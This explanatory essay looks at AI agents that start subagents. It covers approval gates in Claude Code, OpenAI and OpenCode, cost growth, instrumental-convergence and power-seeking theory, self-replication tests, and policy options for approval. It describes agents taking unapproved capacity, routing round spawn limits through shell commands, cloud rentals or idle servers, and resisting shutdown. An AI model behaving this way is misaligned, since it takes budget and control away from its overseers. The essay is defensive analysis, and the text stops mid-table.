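# When AI agents ask for more agents: approval, limits and the risk of unapproved growth

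## What happens when an AI agent asks for more agents

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can pursue a goal without a human directing each step. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again, sometimes for hours. Some agents can also start other agents and give them part of the work, so the number of agents and the cost can change during a job. AI safety researchers watch for agents acquiring extra resources because these help with nearly any goal, including one that nobody intended. Whoever is responsible for the job also wants to know who approved the extra agents and how many are running.

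The model in an agent only produces text. The rest of the agent is the harness, ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls, enforces permissions and starts other agents. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives the details, such as which file to open or which command to run. The harness reads the call, checks it against its rules, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next call.

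Starting another agent, or spawning one, normally goes through the same machinery. That helps anyone who wants to control it, since the model has to go through a program to get a second agent, and people can write rules for programs. (The rules have to cover every route, though. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to launch a second agent program the way it would launch anything else, and a rule on the spawning tool alone would miss that.)

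### One spawn from start to finish

Suppose a company's payment service sometimes charges customers twice, and the company gives a coding agent a $200 budget to fix the problem. This is the lead agent, which divides the task and hands parts of it to other agents. It finds five plausible causes in the code and asks for five subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its task), one to investigate each cause.

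The request is reasonable, because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and five sets of server logs would leave too little room for the rest of the job. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the AI company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends giving side tasks like this to a subagent, which reads the logs in its own window and returns a summary. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* adds that a single agent looking for a bug often settles on the first explanation that fits.

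To start a subagent, the lead's model writes a tool call. In Claude Code, the tool is called Agent, and the call includes a delegation message from the lead, such as "find out whether the retry code can send the same charge twice, and report the file and line". The call can also specify the subagent's type and model.

The harness now checks whether the call is allowed, but not whether the repair needs a sixth agent. An administrator may have forbidden that type of subagent, or all subagents. If too many subagents are already running, Claude Code returns an error with an instruction not to retry, and the lead's model reads that error like any other result.

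If the call passes, the harness opens a new session with a model. As Anthropic describes it, an ordinary subagent starts with its own standing instructions, its own list of tools, the delegation message, and usually the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not get the conversation between the human and the lead agent. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. If the human told the lead earlier that nobody was to touch the live database, an ordinary subagent will not know this unless the lead repeats it or the project files contain it. A permission rule in the harness would apply to the subagent either way.

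OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, offers a similar arrangement to programmers who build on them. Its harness provides actions for creating, messaging, waiting for and interrupting subagents. Each subagent has a separate context, but if the job has a working environment, they all share its files. They also inherit the lead agent's configured connections to outside services, along with the credentials for them.

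The helper then works in its own loop, and its tool calls pass through the harness too. When a call needs a human's permission, Claude Code shows the prompt in the main session and names the helper that made the call. By default, the helper can also use the Agent tool to start more helpers.

Before the helper's report goes back to the lead, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the harness's own messages, because the helper may have read a web page or log file containing planted instructions. It also labels the report as a subagent's output, with a notice that any claim of approval inside it, such as "the user has agreed to five more agents", carries no authority from the user. The lead then reads the reports, combines them and continues the repair.

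OpenAI warns that a completed "create" action does not mean that the subagent has finished its task, so anyone who reads the records afterwards could misinterpret that entry.

### Ordering, asking and starting

People use "the agent asked for more agents" for several different events, and the tool call looks much the same in all of them.

A human can ask for more agents. The user types an instruction to spawn four teammates, or picks a subagent by name from a menu, and the lead agent's model then writes the calls. In both cases the human has decided that there should be more agents, and in the first case also how many.

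Alternatively, the agent can ask for more agents. The lead pauses and asks the human for five helpers, explaining what each would do and what they would cost. The harness holds the spawn until an authorised party allows it. A point where the harness holds an action for approval is called an approval gate. If nobody told the lead to ask, the request is called a self-initiated request.

An agent may also start other agents without asking, which is a normal feature of current products. Once a user has defined a type of subagent, Claude Code delegates to it whenever a task matches its description, "no prompting required", according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. Anthropic also has an experimental feature for teams of agents, which is off until a user enables it. With the feature on, Claude Code launches teammates without asking the user to confirm, according to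 Anthropic. Claude may also name a subagent on its own initiative so that it can message the subagent later, and with the feature on, the name is generally enough to make the subagent a teammate, so a team can form even if the user never mentioned one.

A tool call is, in a sense, a request, so it's easy to mistake the second event for the third. But the lead's request goes to software, which may be set up to approve every request. Whether a person was involved depends on the gate.

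Many real cases fall in between. A user may ask for a team and leave the number to Claude, or mention a subagent in passing and leave Claude to decide whether to delegate. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the programmer's standing instructions tell the agent to give each of two documents to a separate subagent, the user's message asks for two subagents, and a setting caps the number running at once at two. This is about as clear as consent gets, because a person has set the purpose and the number, and the harness enforces the limit. A user who says "use as many helpers as you need" has agreed to the use of helpers but not to a particular number.

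The logs may not show whose idea a spawn was either. OpenAI's record of a spawn identifies the agent that requested the subagent. In the sample with two documents, that would be the main agent, even though a human had explicitly ordered both helpers. An auditor therefore needs the human's messages and the settings as well as the list of spawns.

### From six agents to thirty-one

If each agent on the payment repair costs $4 an hour and runs for the whole six-hour job, one agent costs $24. The hourly price and the length of the job are invented.

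| Arrangement | Agents | Agent-hours | Cost (invented prices) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lead and five helpers | 6 | 36 | $144 |
| The same, and each helper starts five more | 31 | 186 | $744 |

The first arrangement fits the $200 budget with $56 to spare. The second has one lead, five helpers and twenty-five more agents spawned by those helpers, and it costs nearly four times the budget. Just three more spawns anywhere in the group would push the first arrangement over budget, since eight agents cost $192 and nine cost $216.

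Overspending is hard to spot in the individual requests. The lead requests five helpers, which adds $120. If each helper then requests five more, each of those requests also adds $120. A reviewer who compares any one of these six requests with the $200 budget will find that it fits, but together they add $720 to the lead's own $24. Claude Code's default limit of twenty subagents at once would curb this growth, but twenty-one agents running for six hours still cost $504.

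Thirty-one agents cost $124 an hour, so they would have to finish the repair in about 97 minutes to stay within $200. They may not work that quickly. According to Anthropic, a team's cost rises in proportion to its size, but beyond some point additional teammates don't speed up the work proportionally. The company suggests three to five teammates for most jobs.

Real costs can be much higher than $4 an hour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem. They worked for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, the six-agent repair would cost $810. The comparison is rough because the agents were running experiments, which may account for much of the computing. The project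 also shows why people want many agents. The nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

### What else can grow

Capacity means everything that sets how much an agent can do, and the number of agents is only the easiest part of it to count. In the payment repair it could grow in any of these ways:

- The lead gets more agents, as above.
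- The lead gets a larger budget, say $400, or spends the old one faster. In Claude Code the call that starts a subagent can pick its model, so the same five helpers can cost more or less.
- An agent gets wider access, such as a password for the live payment records. A subagent's definition in Claude Code can connect it to an outside service that the lead itself cannot reach.
- An agent gets more running time. A developer can cap the number of turns that a subagent takes, but Anthropic notes that the lead may resume a subagent that has reached its cap. The cap then works as a pause.
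- The lead gets help from agents that already exist. A message to a subagent that has finished its work sets it going again, and Claude Code does not check the ceiling on simultaneous subagents when this happens. The running count can climb past the limit without a single new spawn.

A process that reviews only spawns will catch the first of these forms and may miss the other four. Approving one form can also grant another. When a background subagent needs permission for something, the user can answer for that one action or for the rest of the session. Anthropic points out that a session-long answer applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. A user who means to let one subagent read the payment records may also have let the lead agent read them.

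Silent expansion is growth in capacity that the responsible person neither approved nor was told about. If the lead starts five helpers without asking and then tells the budget owner, the expansion is unapproved but not silent. If the owner had already said the lead could use up to five helpers, the expansion was approved, even if the owner got no message when the helpers started.

The twenty-five extra agents are harder to judge, because the owner approved only the first five helpers. Each of those five had sensible reasons to split its own task among more agents, and together they sent back five summaries. In an interactive Claude Code session, only the summaries from the top layer return to the user. The terminal does show the lower layers as a tree, with a count of descendants beside each row, so an owner who is watching can see them. An owner who left the job to run overnight sees five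 reports in the morning and receives an invoice later. None of the agents hid anything or had any aim beyond fixing the double charges.

Some organisations now run too many agents for people to watch each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, citing Anthropic's own figures, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran. It processed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system checked the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 a week reached a human. Anthropic builds these models, so it surely uses them more heavily than most companies do. Mint does not report how many of the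 30,000 agents were started by a person and how many by another agent.

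## Why an agent's acquisition of resources is treated as a danger

The lead agent in the payment repair and its helpers have harmless goals, but extra resources help with nearly any goal, including harmless ones. AI safety researchers therefore worry that a capable agent would pursue resources as an instrumental goal, meaning a goal that helps it reach another, whatever its developers had asked it to do. They also worry that it would keep acquiring resources past the point where the people in charge would have stopped.

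This argument was originally about machines far more capable than a coding agent on a $200 budget. Most of it still applies to the coding agent, but the part about cost needs to be applied carefully.

### The chess robot and the 32 paperclips

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to show certain tendencies, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

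Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Space, time, matter and energy make almost any goal easier to accomplish. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. That goal doesn't include the interests of the people who currently hold those resources, so the robot has a reason to take the resources and no built-in reason to hold back.

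Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, added that a chess-playing robot should try to copy itself if the copies would let it play more chess. Of his examples, this is the closest to an agent that starts subagents. In his talk, he also suggested that a system barred by its designers from changing its own code might build "proxy agents" to run the changed code instead. Anyone who restricts an agent therefore has to ask whether the restriction also covers the agents it starts.

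Wanting more resources isn't sinister in itself. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of the argument, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get resources from others. A lead agent that pays for a helper out of an approved budget is getting resources through trade.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Together they imply that we can't count on an intelligent agent to have decent goals, but we may still be able to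 predict some of what it would do.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the system feels. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, the thesis only requires an agent to recognize that more resources would help, so a request for them doesn't imply that the agent craves them.

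Even an agent with a limited task can have a reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to repeat the checks again and again. Each round is less useful than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. The same could happen with the payment repair. After the fix passes its tests, the lead could start a helper to review the fix and then another to review the review, with a sensible justification each time.

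The argument depends heavily on resources being easy to acquire, as Bostrom acknowledges. He writes that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find that getting more isn't worth the investment.

### What the mathematics proves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions. The agent scores each region and tries to maximise the total. It divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's score stays the same whatever happens in it.

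Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which later give back the energy used to make them. They prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from a region if the agent is indifferent to the region, the region offers a cheap lunch, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose in the region.

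The proof is short, because extra resources can't hurt an agent in this model. It can always leave them unused.

A toy universe made of bits illustrates this. The agent's goal is to set as many bits as possible to 1, and it can burn one bit for the energy to change another. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, it burns all the region's bits or all but one. Even if it cares about the region, it sets the bits it can to 1 and burns nearly all the others.

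Some critics had argued that intelligent systems would cooperate with humans because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. In the model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more resources than taking them would.

In the payment repair, a helper costs $24 that the agent doesn't get back, so a subagent isn't a "cheap lunch" if the agent counts the budget among its resources. An idle server on the company's network fits the definition better. The lead agent could borrow it and lose nothing, and a goal that concerns only double charges doesn't include the needs of a colleague who has to use the server in an hour.

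*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe a decision-maker moving through a world. The world has a finite set of states. The agent picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

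They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over reward functions R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can expect under R if it starts in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets that whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into a per-step figure, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

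Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent can get only one reward, so the state's power is 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n such options, the power is n/(n + 1). The second option adds about 0.17 and the sixth about 0.02, so each extra option increases power, but by less than the one before.

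Turner and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. As a simple example, suppose the agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one possible final state and the right path leads to three. If the four final states have different rewards, there are 24 ways to distribute those rewards among them. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so going right is optimal for most of the distributions, whichever four rewards are used. More generally, they prove that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the sets don't overlap in certain ways, the larger set is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the smaller set is.

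The main example is shutdown. An agent that has been switched off is in a single state that it can't leave, while a running agent can usually still reach many states. Most ways of rearranging the rewards among states therefore favour staying on.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
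- The world has the right symmetry, meaning that one set of outcomes really does contain a copy of the other.
- "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, as the authors acknowledge, though they add that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid the problem.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Of the two formal papers, only Benson-Tilsen and Soares's has a theorem about taking resources, and it assumes a perfect maximiser in a world they divided into convenient regions.

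### Objections and replies

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to a step in Bostrom's thesis. Even if resources would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that pursuing them is rational. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk.

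To test the thesis, Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices they would make rational. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's current desires, and towards choices that keep more options open later, but no bias towards acquiring resources.

One reply is that resources matter because of what an agent can do with them later, so a decision problem with no later stage leaves out the reason for acquiring them. Gallow does look at sequences of decisions, and finds the bias towards keeping choices open in them. He warns that this differs from a bias towards resources or power, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. Keeping a budget unspent seems to me a clear case of overlap, but starting an extra helper is less clear, since it uses money that could have gone on something else.

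Another reply is that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a very capable system. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. That is a fair point about an imagined superintelligence, but with a coding agent we can check what its developers trained it on and what its instructions tell it to economise. If neither covers money, the agent has little reason to treat a $24 helper as expensive.

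Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also distinguishes power being useful to an agent from the agent pursuing it, and criticises the theorems that people use to infer the second from the first. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument depends on the idea of promoting a goal, which needs explaining. Tarsney (2025) built a formal framework in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and concluded that the claim that agents will pursue power contains some truth but might not predict much.

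Another objection is that real tasks end. The payment repair has a deadline and a definition of success, and an agent that stops when it has succeeded will not take over the company's data centre. The standard reply is the example of the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, but this only works if checking has no downside for the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a reply that depends less on that condition. Some researchers have proposed agents that accept any plan above a certain threshold, instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that building a powerful subagent that does maximise would be a sure way to clear the threshold. An agent with a limited goal could therefore still build such a subagent if that was the easiest way to finish.

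The objection I find hardest to answer is that trained models aren't optimal policies. A language model learns its behaviour from text and training tasks, and nothing guarantees that it will pursue a single goal as far as it can. Turner and colleagues say their results apply only to optimal policies, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can't predict from their model when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. They think a powerful enough system that roughly maximises something would probably strip a region of resources if it could work out how. This is a conditional prediction about future systems, and they don't estimate how likely an agent working on a payment service today is to do the same.

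I think the argument does establish that a harmless goal does not by itself make an agent safe. If resources are useful and the agent's objective doesn't penalize acquiring them, the objective gives the agent no reason to stop.

### When six agents are enough

A small calculation shows how much depends on the price. Suppose that several agents attempt the same task and each succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. One success is worth 100 and extra successes add nothing. Each agent costs 5. (These are invented units, separate from the dollar prices in the payment repair.)

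With n agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. The nth agent changes the outcome only if all the earlier ones fail, so it adds 30 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value.

| Agents | Chance of at least one success | Value added by the last agent | Expected value minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 65.7% | 14.7 | 50.7 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 7.2 | 58.2 |
| 6 | 88.2% | 5.04 | 58.24 |
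| 7 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 56.8 |
| 31 | 99.998% | 0.0007 | −55.0 |

The best number of agents is six, though five is almost as good. The sixth agent adds 5.04 and costs 5, for a net gain of 0.04. The seventh adds about 3.5, which is less than it costs.

If the cost is removed from the agent's objective and nothing else changes, the seventh agent becomes worth having, and so does the thirty-first, which adds 0.0007 to the chance of success. There is no longer a best number of agents. An agent with this objective would ask for another helper every time, and could truthfully say in each request that the helper improves the odds. It would do this without any hidden aim, because whoever wrote the objective left out the cost.

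The example's least realistic assumption is that agents succeed or fail independently. Helpers often run on the same model and read the same logs, so they can all miss the same thing. Suppose that 40% of the time the cause is hidden from every agent, and that otherwise each agent independently finds it with probability 0.5. A single agent still succeeds 30% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The second agent now adds 15 percentage points, the third adds 7.5 and the fourth adds 3.75, so the best number of agents falls to three. The chance of success can't exceed 60%, however many agents are used. If the agents always succeed or fail together, the best number is one.

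This weakens the case for large teams, but an agent whose objective omits the cost of running more agents would still ask for them. In the 60% example, it would ask for a fourth, fifth and sixth agent because each still adds something.

### Three explanations for one request

Suppose the lead agent in the payment repair asks for a sixth helper to search the database code. The task may need one, because the first five helpers found nothing and the database is the next place to look. Or the model may start subagents by habit because training rewarded it for doing so. A third possibility is that the agent is gathering more resources than the repair needs, as an instrumental goal.

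At least one developer has rewarded a model in training for starting other agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct teams of subagents. According to Moonshot's 2026 technical report, the lead agent earned credit for the quality of the final result, plus a bonus for starting subagents and another for subtasks that the subagents completed. Moonshot added the bonus for starting subagents because lead agents in training tended to go back to doing all the work themselves. The completion bonus discouraged the lead agent from starting idle subagents just to collect the other bonus. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training, so that eventually only the result counted.

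That design is reasonable, and it shows that the developer had thought about pointless spawning. It also means that at least one model has, for part of its training, earned reward just for starting agents. A reviewer who sees such a model ask for a helper should consider that the request may be partly habit. A model can pick up a similar habit without any bonus if training scores only the result and ignores the resources used, as in the example without a price.

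The explanations also overlap. A helper that the task needs is a means to an end, so every useful request is instrumental in the plain sense. The dangerous kind of resource-seeking continues past what the task needs. Training may also have produced the resource-seeking, in which case the instrumental explanation and the training explanation are both true.

A single request doesn't show why the agent made it. The tool call looks the same whatever the reason, and the justification might too, since the same model writes both. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% confident that the task needs the helper, 9% confident that the request is a habit from training and 1% confident that the agent is seeking resources. If all three explanations would produce this request equally often, reading it shouldn't change those percentages.

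Someone who can run the agent many times can learn more by changing the circumstances:

| Change | If the task needs helpers | If training rewarded spawning | If the agent seeks resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent can easily do the task | Requests stop | Requests continue, especially on tasks like those in training | Requests continue if the capacity has another use |
| The reviewer refuses | The agent works more slowly or reports that it can't finish | The agent asks again or carries on alone | The agent may look for another route, such as an idle server |
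| The task is finished | The agent lets its helpers go | The agent stops, or starts helpers out of habit | The agent tries to keep its helpers or access |

None of these tests is decisive. An agent that badly needs a helper may also look for another route after a refusal, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it's being tested. Still, a pattern across many runs is much better evidence than the wording of one request.

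A reviewer doesn't always need to know why an agent asked for a helper. The sixth helper costs $24 whatever the reason, and the company can decide whether a search of the database code is worth that much. The reason becomes important when the same agent asks repeatedly or bypasses a refusal.

### Ability and inclination

Most of the numbers are about whether agents can acquire resources on their own, which is a separate question from whether they tend to try.

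The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench to measure whether a model could copy itself and keep the copies running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) divided this ability into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing a copy on other computers, and keeping it running there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families when given ten attempts at each task, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions.

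The models could rent machines from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models didn't pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly. Later in 2025, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two newer models had succeeded on more than 60% of its self-replication tests, but it thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 2025 failures aren't a reliable guide to what agents can't do now.

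An agent's ability to rent cloud machines matters even to someone who isn't concerned with self-replication. The agent could use it to add capacity that a rule on the spawning tool would miss, just as it could with shell commands.

These tests provide little evidence about inclination, because the researchers told the models to replicate. The institute also reported in 2025 that it hadn't seen a model try to replicate spontaneously. That is somewhat reassuring, but copying one's own weights to another computer is an extreme form of acquisition, and an agent that never attempts it might still start ten more helpers than anyone wanted. To measure how inclined agents are to acquire resources in everyday work, a tester would give them ordinary tasks, make extra capacity available without mentioning it, and count how often they took more than the task needed.

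Developers already name resource acquisition in the rules they write for their models. The autumn 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to pursue certain goals as ends in themselves, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or credentials. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways.

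Both rules allow an agent to acquire some resources in the course of its work. OpenAI's rule depends on whether the agent seeks resources as an end in themselves, which an outsider can't determine from a request. Anthropic's depends on whether the acquisition is authorised, which a company can check if it has said what it authorises. A lead agent that asks for a sixth helper complies with both rules, but neither rule specifies whether it may start that helper without asking.

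## Deciding which new agents and resources need approval

Before the payment repair starts, the company can decide whether the lead agent may start a helper that nobody requested. The harness can forbid it, require a person's approval each time, permit it within a pre-approved allowance (a stated amount of capacity that the agent may use without asking again), or permit it and keep a log. The company can apply different rules to different requests. For example, it might let an agent freely start helpers that read logs, but require it to ask before starting anything that can see customers' card details.

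### Four rules for a spawn that nobody ordered

A ban on starting subagents is the easiest rule to check, because any subagent breaks it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses as they stood in July 2026. Two of them, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent, have no means of starting subagents. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, hides a tool from the model if the tool is fully denied.

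A ban on helpers slows the work. If the payment repair divides perfectly, one agent would need 36 hours to do what the lead and five helpers do in six, and either way the cost would be $144.

A ban on spawning can also leave agents another way to start new agents. Pi, another open-source harness in the study, has no spawning tool in its core. Its developers' sample extension adds subagents by launching more copies of Pi as ordinary programs, and an agent with a shell could do the same.

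If the harness asks for approval each time, a person judges each request before any money is spent on it. That takes a lot of attention. The thirty extra agents in the thirty-one-agent version of the repair would mean thirty prompts, which would take an hour at two minutes each. Work can also stall if nobody is there to answer. Spence's *Enable Team Mode in Claude Code* warns that this happens to teammates waiting on permission prompts. Those prompts concern what a teammate does after its launch, but a lead waiting for permission to spawn would get stuck too.

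The harness therefore needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers an approval request. Claude Code's question dialogs used to continue by default if the user didn't respond. Anthropic (2026) changed this in the summer, and the dialogs now wait unless the user opts into a timeout. OpenCode rejects every permission request when it runs without a user present. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can pass a command that needs approval to a second model, and if that model times out or returns a garbled answer, the command doesn't run. Waiting and refusing both slow the work down, but if the harness treats silence as consent, requests go through unreviewed whenever the owner is away.

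People who see a lot of approval prompts look for ways to get fewer. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, in April 2026 the company added a command that searches past sessions for common read-only tool calls and proposes a list to approve in advance. Approving read-only calls this way is sensible, but a user who does the same for spawning agents lets the system create more of them without asking, probably without having set a limit on how many.

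If the owner sets an allowance before the job starts, the agent doesn't have to wait for approval each time it wants a helper. A harness can enforce a limit such as "up to five read-only helpers, for at most six hours each." But the owner has to pick the figures before anyone knows how hard the bug is. If they are too low, the agent will have to ask for approval again, and if they are too high, it can waste money while staying within its allowance.

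An allowance has to cover the total number of agents started during the whole job. A limit of three subagents at once would still let 36 run over six hours if each finished in half an hour. And if the first agent can start five helpers and each helper can start five more, the owner has unknowingly approved 31 agents, including the first.

Permitting a spawn and logging it doesn't delay the job, and this approach suits spawns that cost little and can't do much damage. But it only helps if someone reads the log in time to act on it, and the log may be incomplete. In OpenAI's Agents API, a service for programmers who build agents, the application receives an event with the new subagent's ID, but OpenAI notes that entries about coordination can omit the text of messages between agents. Each subagent's saved history is available, but someone has to fetch it.

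### When asking is worth the trouble

A rough calculation helps in choosing between these rules. Asking is worthwhile if

chance the owner would refuse × chance the reviewer notices the problem × loss if the spawn goes ahead > cost of asking.

Suppose the owner would refuse one request in ten, the reviewer catches every such request, and each decision takes five minutes of an engineer's time, worth $5. (These figures are invented.) Asking about a single $24 helper saves $2.40 on average, so it isn't worth $5. Asking once about all five helpers, which cost $120 together, saves $12 on average if the owner would refuse one such batch in ten. If wrongly creating a helper with the password to the live payment records would do $20,000 of damage on average, asking saves $2,000, or $1,000 if the reviewer notices only half the problems.

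The formula misses growth through many small requests. If an agent adds thirty helpers at $24 each, no single helper would justify asking the reviewer. With an allowance, the reviewer decides on the total once and can save their attention for requests that could do serious harm.

### How the rules changed in Claude Code

Anthropic's agent teams used to ask for approval before creating teammates, but no longer do. Each teammate is a full Claude Code session with its own context window, and teammates can message one another directly. When the feature launched in February 2026, Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* explained that the user switches it on and describes the team they want in plain language, and Claude then spawns the teammates.

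In April 2026, Claude could also propose a team itself, but the user had to confirm it first, according to Claude Almanac's *Agent Teams*, an independent guide. By early October, Anthropic was documenting the current behaviour, in which teams form without confirmation, so the rule had changed in between.

The rules for ordinary subagents also changed. In April, Claude Almanac listed them as unable to start their own subagents, but Anthropic's *What's new* digest for 8–12 June announced that they now could. In July, Tech Dev Notes told users upgrading to version 2.1.215 to expect fewer unsolicited subagents on ordinary multi-step requests, and to ask explicitly if they wanted several.

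A company that enabled teams in April and relied on the confirmation would have lost its approval step by October without changing its settings. It's safer to write the rule into the company's own configuration and test it after each update by having an agent try to create another agent that the rule forbids.

Anthropic says Claude now neither starts nor proposes teammates while agent teams are switched off. Once they are switched on, there is no hard limit on the number of teammates. Teammates can't start other teammates, but they can still run ordinary subagents, so the ban on nested teams doesn't stop growth after one generation.

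The user may not be the person who turned teams on. A project's settings file overrides the user's own, so opening a project that enables teams could turn them back on for a developer who had disabled them. An organisation's centrally managed settings override both, so a company-wide rule belongs there. Claude Code checks the setting again at each spawn, so a user can turn teams off without restarting the session. Scripted sessions with no user present can use subagents but can't form teams.

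One of the feature's approvals is automatic, so it isn't a useful check. If the lead is in plan mode, where Claude Code restricts it to reading and planning, a teammate it starts must write a plan and send it to the lead for approval before making changes. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, and the lead doesn't review it, so an auditor who sees "approved" in the records can conclude only that the plan arrived. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

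According to the February release note *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.33*, Anthropic added a way to restrict which types of subagent an agent may start. A company can therefore define a log-reading type with few tools and allow only that type.

### OpenAI, OpenCode and the other harnesses

OpenAI offers subagents to programmers through two interfaces. In its Responses API, where a program sends a request and gets a model's response, one setting lets the main agent start a tree of subagents. By default, three subagents can be active at once across the tree. Programmers can raise that number without a ceiling, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the total number of subagents or on depth, which is the number of generations below the main agent. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* gave the same defaults in July 2026, when the feature covered only the GPT-5.6 models.

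OpenAI's servers carry out these spawns, and OpenAI tells programmers that their applications shouldn't execute the calls themselves. The application therefore has no obvious place to hold a spawn for approval. A programmer can instruct the main agent not to spawn unless the user explicitly asks, and OpenAI supplies sample wording for this and for the opposite instruction, to delegate proactively. Telling the agent not to spawn may work well most of the time, but it relies on the model to follow the instruction.

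Although the application couldn't hold the creation of a helper for approval, the programmer can still require approval for some of what the helper does. When any agent in the tree calls a function that the programmer defined, the application is what runs it, so it could hold a helper's request to read the payment records until someone approves it.

In the Agents API, delegation is also off until a programmer enables it, and the default limit is six subagents at once. OpenAI applies the setting when a session starts. Editing a stored agent affects only later sessions, so a programmer can't use it to reduce the number of subagents in a running session.

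In OpenCode, the main agent can start subagents, but those can't start more unless the user allows it for a particular type of agent. Barbaste and colleagues found that once the user allows this, there is no numerical limit on how many generations can follow. OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default and prompts the user for actions like reading files of secrets or reaching outside the project folder, so the main agent can apparently start subagents without a prompt.

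The table combines the two companies' documentation with what Barbaste and colleagues found in the July 2026 code.

| System | Delegation as supplied | Limits as supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, subagents | Available | 20 at once; subagents can start more |
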